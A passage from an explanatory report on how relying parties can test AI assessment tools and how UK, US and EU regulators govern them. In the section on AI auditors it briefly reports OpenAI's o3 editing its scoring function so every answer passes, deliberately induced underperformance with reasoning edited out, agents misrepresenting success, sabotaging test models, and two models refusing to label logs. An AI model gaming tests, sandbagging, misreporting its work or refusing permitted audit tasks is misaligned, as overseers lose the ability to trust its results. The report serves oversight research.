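One reply is that the evidence on people is less bleak than this. The Allegheny study, which Green mentions only briefly, is an exception, and it involved trained staff making real decisions. The later bail study largely supports Green, but concludes that no single oversight policy suits everyone, because the best judges add something that the algorithm lacks. Green also accepts that better designs, including having people make their own judgment first, might help, but says how much is an open question.

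Another reply is that Green's examples mostly concern predictions about people. An overseer can't look up whether a defendant will miss a court date, but a lawyer can check a flag on clause 14 by reading the clause. That is easier than finding the clause in the first place, so the mismatch between the staff's abilities and their task largely disappears for flagged contracts. It remains for unflagged contracts, which nobody can check quickly.

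Green's proposal also depends on human judgement, since officials and the public would have to weigh the evidence about a tool. But they would have more time than a judge in a five-minute hearing. These replies don't answer the strongest part of the argument, which is that a rule requiring a person to review each finding is no evidence that the review works. Deloitte told the Australian government that its staff had reviewed the AI's output, but the report still contained the invented books.

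### When a score counts as the decision

An organisation can get around restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but not how it had weighted her data, because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

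Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court set out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's software clearly produced the score automatically, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score could be a decision.

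The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender is the one that formally refuses the loan. It read the word "decision" as broad enough to cover a calculated probability that somebody will repay. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

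A provider's score therefore isn't mere advice just because the customer could in theory override it. But the Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took its description of the banks' behaviour from the German court. A bank that properly reviewed each case and followed the score in 80% of them might or might not be relying on it too much.

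An operator that has its staff disagree more often, to be safe, won't necessarily get better decisions. Some official guidance that Green reviewed suggests that people who agree with an algorithm too often aren't really deciding, but Lawyer B, who rejected 58% of the flags and did worse than chance, would pass a test that counted only disagreements. A bank would find it harder than the law firm to show that overrides improve decisions, because nobody learns whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

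## Tests that a relying party can run

A contract tool is easier to check than a credit score, because a lawyer can always reread the contract. Testing it doesn't require access to the model, the prompt or the threshold. The company buying the business mostly needs a way to run contracts through the tool and see the results, either with its own account or through its law firm.

Before submitting anything, the company should write down the claim it is testing, the number of cases and the result that would refute the claim. A reasonable standard is that a result refutes a claim if it would occur less than 5% of the time when the claim is true. A company that runs seven tests at this standard has up to a 30% chance of wrongly refuting at least one true claim, so it should repeat a failed test with new contracts before accusing anyone.

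### Cases with known answers

The company can test the provider's error rates most directly on contracts that its lawyers have already read in full, for instance in an earlier deal. The contracts have to fit the scope statement, or the provider can fairly reject the result. The number of bad contracts among them determines how well the test can check a claim such as 80% recall.

| Bad contracts submitted | Result that refutes 80% recall | Chance of that result if recall is really 70% | Chance if recall is really 60% |
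|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 or fewer caught | 23% | 58% |
| 50 | 34 or fewer caught | 43% | 90% |
| 100 | 72 or fewer caught | 70% | Over 99% |

Fifty bad contracts will usually expose a tool that misses four in ten, but not one that misses three in ten.

Testing for false alarms requires sound contracts. The provider's figures imply that the tool flags 10% of these, so 16 or more flags on 100 sound contracts would refute those figures. This is a better test than measuring precision, which changes with the share of bad contracts in the test set.

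In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran a known-answer test on language models that search the logs of AI agents for misbehaviour. The logs came from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and has used AI to read logs in an investigation. METR's collection holds 10,919 logs of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People had checked 2,690 of them and found misbehaviour in 1,676. In one, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a program but instead edited the function that scored it so that every answer would pass.

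With false alarms on 5% of the harmless logs, the best of the AI auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the deliberate underperformance. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results were comparable. An operator that switched to either model could have stopped getting audits without noticing, unless its tool reported refusals as "not assessed".

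Both detection rates depend on how METR got its examples. It found the cheating partly by searching for keywords and unusual scores, which probably favours conspicuous cases. It produced most of the underperformance by instructing a model to do badly, then having another model edit the instruction out of the written reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and doesn't consider good results on its data enough to show that real risks would be detected.

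When misbehaviour is rare, an auditor with a 5% false alarm rate can also be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If 200 of 10,000 sessions were bad, this auditor, with 80% recall, would flag 160 of them and 490 harmless sessions, so about three quarters of its flags would be false.

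Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. To make that estimate, a tester has to correct for the auditor's errors:

> true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In this example the auditor flags 6.5% of the sessions, and the formula correctly gives 2%. But if the tester took the false alarm rate to be 6% instead of 5%, the same flags would give an estimate of 0.7%. When misbehaviour is rare, the estimate is therefore only as accurate as the tester's figure for the false alarm rate, and that rate may differ between real work and METR's logs.

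### Planted faults

A company that doesn't have 50 bad contracts can make some from sound ones by deleting the liability cap from some and writing a 24-month automatic renewal into others. It also has to test the tool on the unaltered originals, because a tool that flags everything would catch every planted fault.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to plant ten kinds of flaw, such as omissions and contradictions, in more than 7,500 contracts. On commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall above 90% but a precision of only about 49%. The published figures imply that about half of the test contracts were unaltered and that the model flagged roughly 95% of those too. Newer models may do much better, but a tester who submitted only the altered contracts couldn't have told a model that detects flaws from one that flags nearly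 every contract.

A flag should count as a catch only if it cites the planted clause. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review short pieces of chip-design code, half of them faulty, and checked the reasons for every correct detection. Overall, 94% of the detections named the real fault. But Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty pieces as faulty and gave the right reason for only 41%.

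The tool may also find a real fault that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and acknowledges that its scoring counted any other fault the models found as a false alarm. The company can avoid this by having a lawyer read each unexpected flag before scoring it.

Somebody should also read the altered contracts. In the experiment behind *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit cut off some of the test texts and created a false effect. Larger samples and a replication made the effect more convincing, and the researchers found the fault by reading the texts.

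The biggest problem with planted faults is that they can be easier to find than real ones. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied a personal collection of notes and scripts that AI coding agents edited every day under written rules. Once a month, a language model checked the documentation for out-of-date statements. To test this check, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took a copy of the collection from just before a clean-up, which contained 47 known out-of-date statements, and planted 20 more errors. Three Claude models then each ran the check three times.

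| Model | Average recall on real errors | Average recall on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Recall on the planted errors depended heavily on their type. The models caught every wrong schedule, because another document plainly contradicted it, but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script did. Twelve of the 47 real errors went undetected in all nine runs. The gap in recall between planted and real errors may be wider than the table suggests, because an earlier AI check had found 22 of the real errors, so the list favoured errors that a model can detect. But this is one person's collection, and the planted errors weren't matched in type to the real ones, so differences in type may explain part of the gap.

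Mahmud's study compares the two kinds of fault more fairly because it used the same 42 chip designs for both. The real faults were mistakes that language models made when writing the code, and the planted ones were small changes to correct code, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones, a threefold difference, though both rates are low.

A poor score on well-made planted faults is therefore strong evidence against a tool, but a good score is only weak evidence that the tool is reliable. The company can make a good score stronger evidence by copying faults from real contracts, including awkward ones such as a liability term in a schedule that overrides the cap in the main text.

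Planted faults can also test the people around the tool. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that commit sabotage. Its automated auditor alone identified only one of them, and the evidence against the other two came from a person who read the most suspicious transcripts. If the law firm agreed, the company could hide a few altered contracts among the real ones and see which reach the final list. Someone has to keep a record of the altered contracts and remove them before the client acts on the list.

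### Duplicates, altered copies and cases outside the scope

To test a claim about repeatability, the company submits the same 200 contracts twice, a few days apart. If the provider claims that 99% of findings stay the same, six or more changes would refute the claim. The tool might recognise a file and return a stored finding, so the company should make a trivial change to each contract before resubmitting it, such as adding a blank line.

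Passing this test isn't evidence of accuracy. When Mahmud had three models answer each item five times, all five of a model's answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the items, and the models' mistakes were mostly consistent too.

If the provider claims that layout doesn't affect the findings, the company can test this by submitting a copy with the schedules reordered or the files converted to another format. The claim fails if clearly more findings change between the original and the altered copy than between identical copies, for example 25 of 200 instead of 5.

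If the provider claims that its explanations give the cause of a flag, the company can test this by changing the stated cause, for instance by capping the liability in clause 14 of the packaging agreement. If the tool still flags the agreement and cites clause 14, the explanation is wrong or the tool has misread the new clause.

Deleting a clause tests whether the tool reads the contract or guesses from what such contracts usually say. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also hides clauses, but to measure how well a reader can infer the missing term from the rest of the document. In one example, an agency's contract with a rapper said that the agency would keep its commission even if the concert didn't take place. The researchers hid that clause, described a cancelled concert and asked whether the agency was owed its commission. The original contract supplied the right answer, so they didn't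 need experts to agree on one. A contract tool should report that the clause is missing instead of inferring the term, and it fails the test if it reports a cap that the company has deleted.

To test the scope statement, the company submits contracts that the tool is supposed to reject. A single "no flag" result refutes the claim that the tool marks such contracts "not assessed". If the tool wrongly accepts one out-of-scope contract in 20, the company needs to submit 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Cases near the boundary are the most informative, such as a 101-page agreement when the limit is 100 pages, or an English agreement with one schedule in French. The company also includes some in-scope contracts, because otherwise a tool that rejected everything would pass.

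### A blind sample of unflagged contracts

None of these tests shows how many bad contracts the tool missed in the pile the company is buying. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading flagged items alone can't put any useful limit on the number missed. Two piles could have identical flagged contracts while one had no bad contracts among the rest and the other had hundreds. To estimate the number missed, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged contracts.

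The company can run this test without access to the tool. It needs the 865 unflagged contracts, which a buyer can usually request from the seller, and lawyers to read some of them. These should be mixed with flagged contracts so that the lawyers don't know which ones the tool flagged.

If a share p of the contracts in a very large pile is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a random sample of 300 contains no bad contracts, we can be 95% confident that the rate in the pile is below about 1%. With a sample of 100, the limit is about 3%.

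In a pile of 865, a sample of 300 is a large part of the whole, so the exact calculation gives a slightly better result. The chance that a sample of 100 misses all 10 bad contracts is the number of ways to choose 100 from the 855 sound ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 100 from all 865:

> C(855, 100) / C(865, 100) ≈ 0.29

| Unflagged contracts read | Chance of missing all 10 bad ones | Most bad contracts that could remain if none turn up (95% confidence) | Lowest recall consistent with this |
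|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 48 | 45% |
| 100 | 29% | 24 | 63% |
| 200 | 7% | 11 | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 7 | 85% |

The last column assumes that lawyers have also read every flagged contract and found the 40 bad ones. If the unflagged contracts could include 24 more, the tool may have caught only 40 of 64 bad contracts.

The sample can also provide evidence against the provider's claim. A recall of 80% implies about 10 missed contracts in this pile. If there were exactly 10, a sample of 300 would contain seven or more of them only about 2% of the time, so finding seven would be good evidence that recall is below 80%.

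A low rate of missed faults doesn't guarantee good recall if faults are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a pile in which 1% of all items matter. If an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the pile, the tool could still have missed half of the items that matter.

Researchers who use AI to sort papers for literature reviews face the same problem. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), the author checked 200 of the 980,323 records discarded at an early stage and found none that belonged in the review. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, or about 14,600 wrongly discarded records, almost as many as the 14,767 the review included. The sample alone therefore can't rule out that the review missed about half of the relevant literature, though the true number may be close to zero and the paper doesn't present its samples as estimates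 of the total error.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reports 99.1% recall for Claude Opus 4.8, which excluded 2,067 of 2,245 records. That figure covers only the records people rechecked, which were every record the model kept but only 207 of those it excluded. They found that the model had wrongly excluded one of the 207. At the same rate, it would have wrongly excluded about nine of the other 1,860, and the paper gives a range of 0 to 50. Nine more misses would lower the recall to about 92%, and 50 would lower it to about 69%.

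An auditor cannot avoid most of this reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of unflagged items an auditor must read grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses the auditor wants to rule out, even if the auditor chooses each item based on the previous ones. A company that wants to halve the number of bad contracts that could remain must therefore read about twice as many contracts.

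Their guarantees also require the tester to fix the tool's settings and the sampling rule before looking at any answers. If the law firm lowers the threshold after a bad result, it needs a new sample. If the lawyers overlook one bad contract in ten, a clean sample of 300 gives only about as much assurance as 270 contracts checked without mistakes.

### Replaying old findings

The company can also resubmit contracts from last spring and compare the new findings with the stored ones. If the version record shows no change since then, the number of findings that differ should be about the same as for two duplicates submitted on different days. If it is much larger, the tool may have been changed without notice, or the record may be incomplete.

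A replay can also test whether the provider has fixed a known fault. If the provider says the tool now reads schedules properly, the company can resubmit the contracts whose schedule terms the tool missed. It should also resubmit some contracts whose schedule terms the tool caught, to show how many findings change by chance.

Replays can be very cheap. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures of the coding agents, with and without the fix for each, and the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old failure didn't occur even without the fix. A successful replay therefore doesn't prove that a fix worked, though three runs per condition are too few to prove that the fixes were unnecessary. A relying party can't remove the provider's fix to check, but it may not mind as long as the tool now catches the clause.

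The study also shows how a replay can go wrong. The agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines in the notes looked imminent. A rule about urgent deadlines then made the agents decline seven of the 30 runs. A contract tool that checks whether a renewal date is near could give a different finding when replayed for the same reason, so the company should ask whether the tool uses today's date.

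### Obstacles

Many relying parties have no right to run these tests. An investor who reads a company's accounts can't submit entries to the auditor's ledger tool, and a provider's terms may forbid customers to publish test results or submit cases in bulk. But the company buying the business can make testing a condition of hiring the law firm. It should ask for a set number of test submissions, the full findings and notice of any version change.

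The main cost is the lawyers' time. At 20 minutes per contract, reading 300 unflagged contracts takes 100 hours, about a third of the time it would take to read all 865. For a single deal, the company might prefer to read everything. Sampling is more worthwhile for larger piles, because 300 clean contracts put the rate below about 1% whether the pile has 3,000 contracts or 30,000.

Confidentiality can prevent a test. The company may not want to send its contracts to the provider, and removing the names could change the findings. The provider may not want anyone to inspect its model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one solution. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with previously unused safety prompts. AVERI and Google approved the code, and the encrypted prompts and the model then ran in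 a protected part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The test showed that the method works, but AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so outsiders learned little about the model.

Lawyers may also disagree about the right answers. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 published tests of AI systems. The auditor reported major problems, such as ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, in 25.7% of the tasks. That figure is uncertain because, on one test, the auditor clearly identified 14 of the 21 problems that the test's maintainers had fixed, and some of its other reports may have been mistaken.

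A few mislabeled test cases can distort a result. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty pieces of code weren't faulty, and that these six accounted for half the faults the models had apparently missed. For the contract tool, two lawyers should independently judge each test contract before seeing any findings. The company can then report the results with and without the contracts on which the lawyers disagree. If the tool passes only when the disputed contracts are left out, the lawyers need to settle what counts as a fault before anyone blames the tool.

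Finally, a provider can tune its tool to tests it has seen, and it may see a test contract as soon as a relying party submits it. METR kept about a third of its logs private partly for this reason. *Generative Gap Filling* used recent contracts from a paywalled archive of US court records because such contracts are less likely to have been in a model's training data. A relying party can save some unused test contracts for each later round and submit them through the same account as its ordinary work.

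The tests should also look like ordinary work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to distinguish an automated audit's transcripts from real use. The score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditing program could use real instructions, tools and code. The models cheated about as often either way, but making the tests realistic takes little effort when the company already has real contracts to alter.

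| Claim | Test | Cases needed | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 10% of sound contracts flagged | Known answers | 50 to 100 bad and 100 sound contracts | Anyone with such contracts and access to the tool |
| Catches a particular fault | Planted faults | 50 altered contracts and their originals | Anyone with access to the tool |
| Same finding on a rerun | Duplicates | 200 contracts, twice | Anyone with access to the tool |
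| Layout doesn't matter; explanations name the cause | Altered copies | 200 contracts for layout, a few dozen flagged ones for causes | Anyone with access to the tool |
| "Not assessed" outside the scope | Out-of-scope cases | About 60 contracts | Anyone with access to the tool |
| Few bad contracts left unflagged | Blind reading | 300 unflagged contracts | Anyone with the whole pile, even without the tool |
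| Version unchanged, or fault fixed | Replay | 200 old contracts with stored findings | Anyone who kept the findings and has access to the tool |

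## What regulators and standards bodies require

The company buying the business has to negotiate for these tests because its law firm's contract tool falls outside all four regimes compared here. The regimes cover company audits in the UK, banks in the US, high-risk AI in the EU and medical software in the US. This section compares whether each regime requires someone to document the tool's scope, explanations, versions, overrides and monitoring, who may see the record, and whether the rule is binding.

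### Records of AI tools in UK audits

In June 2025, alongside its review of six large firms, the FRC published guidance on documenting AI tools. The guidance divides the documentation between the firm's central files and the audit file, which holds the evidence for one audit.

| | Central record | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the tool does and the criteria for using it | Why this audit met the criteria |
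| Explanation | How the firm made the tool explainable enough for its use | How the team used the output |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | Version of the tool and model, with the data, prompts and settings the team used |
| Approval | The tests and other certification steps | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit |

A team can leave out the version number if the software blocks every version except the latest approved one and the firm records that control centrally. The approval dates then show which version the team used. Some outside suppliers update their tools continuously, without version numbers. The firm then documents how it makes sure the tool remains suitable, but nobody could later establish which version produced a finding.

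A team that runs a tool several times may choose to document every run or only the last. Documenting only the last saves paperwork, but it would also hide the earlier runs if a team reran the tool until an awkward flag disappeared. Tools that only draft text or answer questions may need no record on the audit file, although a tool of this kind produced Deloitte's invented references in Australia.

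The guidance includes a hypothetical example in which an audit firm uses an AI tool to look for fraud in a retailer's ledger. The tool scores how unusual each entry is. It would miss entries that the retailer regularly posts to strange accounts, because they aren't unusual for that ledger, so the firm also uses fixed rules that look for odd pairs of accounts. The tool shows which features made an entry stand out, and the auditors have to consider whether those features make sense.

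The tool flagged some entries because their amounts were unusual for their description and posting time. The auditors found that the amounts were correct, so they suspected a problem with the other entries that had the same description, none of which the tool had flagged. Those entries were genuine transactions with the wrong description. The tool's explanation led the auditors to check unflagged entries that they would otherwise have ignored. This worked because the mistake had also affected some flagged entries. Auditors would have no such clue to a fault that affected only unflagged entries.

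The guidance isn't prescriptive, and the regulator assesses firms only against the UK's auditing and quality management standards. Those standards are binding and already require firms to document their technology and the evidence for their conclusions.

### Generative AI in UK audits

In March 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which takes several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group that includes representatives of eight audit firms developed the guidance, partly to codify good practice the regulator had already seen. That may explain why the guidance leaves so much to the firms' judgement.

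The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of risk to audit quality:

- **Deficient output:** the tool gets something wrong, for example by omitting an important clause.
- **Misuse of output:** the output is fine but the auditor misreads it. In the guidance's example, a tool summarises any leases it finds in a set of contracts. The auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and doesn't look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.
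- **Non-compliant methodology:** everyone follows the firm's method, but the method doesn't meet auditing standards. A tool can read every contract where an auditor would test a sample, but what it shows about each contract may be less conclusive.

A firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so certifying it to find leases wouldn't cover using it to find unlimited liability. The firm may define the use broadly, but then it has more to test. Firms usually can't inspect a language model's training data, so testing matters more than it does for ordinary software. The guidance suggests testing the tool on ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of other cases, and cases chosen to test for known weaknesses. It sets no minimum recall, because the acceptable error rate depends on how the auditors will use and review the output.

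The guidance lists five reasons to recertify a tool: an update that materially alters its performance, a materially different use, observed problems, a change in standards or policies, and the passing of time. In 2024, most of the six large firms recertified tools only when the tools changed, so their practice then was narrower than the guidance. A firm can't know whether an update has materially altered a tool's performance until it tests the new version, and rerunning a reference set after every update would be an easy way to do that.

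How much a person has to review depends on how the tool is used. The guidance gives two examples. In one, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. In the other, a tool helps auditors choose which sales contracts to test. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds or bonuses, and evaluates those that need judgement. Ordinary software then calculates a score for each contract, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

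To check the tool's classification, the auditors consider whether the results fit what they know about the company, and while testing the selected contracts they watch for signs that the others are riskier than expected. Nobody checks the classification of each contract. Reading a random sample of the unselected contracts would be a stronger check. In the tool's favour, audits aim for reasonable rather than absolute assurance, and an auditor who picks a sample by hand also leaves most contracts unread.

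Two of the suggested safeguards depend on the model accurately judging its confidence and reporting its reasoning. The prompts tell it to refer a question to a person when it isn't confident, but the guidance warns that models can sound confident when they are wrong. The firm in the example therefore sensibly includes deliberately ambiguous contracts in its tests. The guidance also suggests showing the model's chain of thought to prevent misinterpretation. A chain of thought often leaves out what influenced the model's answer, so the accompanying references to the source are probably more useful.

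Practitioners found the guidance helpful but incomplete. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, Daniel Clark complains that the guidance buries automation bias in one paragraph, though it mentions the problem briefly in several places. Clark also wanted advice on what to ask suppliers, because most AI in audit comes as a feature of an existing product. Ian Pay adds that smaller firms don't have the specialist teams that the guidance assumes.

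The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. The FRC plans to publish its observations, which don't appear to be out yet. Inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI in the past year's audits, although some firms had begun using it to perform audit procedures and write audit documents. Using AI to score transactions was increasingly common.

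### Model risk guidance for US banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of statistical models. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 describes three parts of validation. A bank examines whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. It also compares the model's output with what happened, such as predicted defaults with real ones. Finally, it monitors whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its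 use.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who know enough to find a fault and have enough influence to get it fixed. When a bank buys a model, the supplier may withhold the code and data, but the bank should still understand the design, validate the model and compare its results with actual outcomes.

SR 26-2 drops some of the specific advice in SR 11-7. SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval. SR 11-7 also told them to track overrides and analyse how they turned out, and it treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need revision. SR 26-2 doesn't mention overrides, which is a loss because they can show where a model fails.

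The largest gap in SR 26-2 is in a footnote, which excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such tools. SR 26-2 also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a bank used a language model to find the liability clause in a contract and a fixed rule to flag the contract if there was no cap, SR 26-2 would cover neither part of that tool, though it would cover an older statistical fraud model.

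Even where it applies, SR 26-2 isn't binding. The agencies won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It isn't clear whether the agencies have issued the request, which would gather views but not set a rule. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

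Bank regulators have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that these agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

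The OCC (2026) published a framework that is meant to help examiners evaluate what it calls "Super Intelligence" in banks, including in credit decisions and fraud detection. It covers permitted use, human control, monitoring, testing and documentation, and seems to fill much of the gap left by SR 26-2. But its risk tiers are only illustrative, and it is addressed to examiners, whose findings are confidential, so a borrower or investor wouldn't learn them.

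### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Most of its requirements for assessment tools apply only to those classed as high-risk. Breaches of the main duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as much medical software does. It can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes selecting job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The list would cover the score that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, but it expressly exempts tools for detecting financial fraud from the credit category. It doesn't include the contract tool, the auditor's ledger tool or a model that grades a chatbot's answers.

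Listed uses are also exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Many providers of assessment tools could argue that their tools qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a provider couldn't claim it for a tool that produces personal credit scores.

Five articles cover most of the properties discussed so far.

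| Article | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 13 | The provider supplies instructions stating the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks, and how to interpret its output |
| 14 | The people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it |
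| 15 | Its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate and stay consistent throughout its life |
| 72 | The provider follows a written plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance after sale |

Article 13 comes close to requiring a testable scope statement, because the provider must declare accuracy figures that someone could prove wrong. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", and Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. A credit model with modest accuracy could therefore comply if that accuracy was appropriate for its purpose and the provider declared it.

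The provider's technical documentation must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. But Article 12 leaves out some of what a version record needs, such as the full prompt and the threshold behind each finding. Providers and operators (which the Act calls "deployers") must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute over a loan refused two years ago.

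Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system. It doesn't require evidence that their overrides improve decisions, which was the core of Green's objection to human oversight policies. The operator must assign competent, trained people to oversee the system, but the Act sets no limit on how often they may accept its wrong findings.

Authorities can demand the documentation and logs, and in some circumstances the source code. Operators get the instructions. Under Article 86, a person affected by certain decisions based on a listed high-risk system can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right adds to those the Court of Justice recognised in CK's case, but it doesn't let anyone run the system on new inputs.

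As adopted, the Act applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. Anyone relying on these articles should check the current text to see whether they apply yet.

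### Medical software in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, it must support recommendations to a health professional, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

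A program that recommends a drug could meet the last condition by showing the guideline and test results behind the recommendation, so that users can check it. The FDA's 2022 guidance said developers should describe in plain language the software's purpose, intended patients, required inputs, logic, data and validation. It also gave software that alerts clinicians to sepsis as an example of a device, although hospitals had already been using Epic's first sepsis model for years. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

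Under this test, a tool can avoid FDA review by explaining its advice well. That is sensible if clinicians check the basis for the advice, but the test requires only that they be able to, and the trial with planted errors in Pakistan shows that even trained doctors can miss serious mistakes. A fluent explanation might also satisfy a reader without reflecting how the tool reached its advice. The federal model card rule for health records covers predictive tools whether or not they are devices. When it ends on 28 December, a predictive tool that passes the FDA's test will need neither FDA review nor a federal model card.

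The FDA can approve some changes to software that is a medical device in advance. The developer submits a *predetermined change control plan* containing the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on each hospital's patients if the new version reaches a set recall on separate test data. The developer can then make that change without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

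This is the clearest rule in any of the four regimes on when a new version needs fresh approval. The developer sets the test before seeing the result, and the FDA agrees to it. But the plan covers only changes the developer makes on purpose, so it wouldn't catch a fall in accuracy caused by a hospital's new laboratory equipment. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a hospital may never realise that the software caused a missed sepsis case.

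### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

If none of these regimes covers a tool, its provider may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 instead. This voluntary international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to develop or run AI. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as intended use, testing, event logs, monitoring and information for users. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

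The certificate shows that an auditor found the management system met the standard. It doesn't certify any tool's accuracy. The contract tool's provider could measure recall carefully, find that the tool catches half of the bad contracts, record the result and keep its certificate. A buyer should ask which products and offices the certificate covers, which controls the provider left out, and what the provider's own tests found.

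### Gaps between the regimes

| | UK audit | US banks | EU high-risk AI | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
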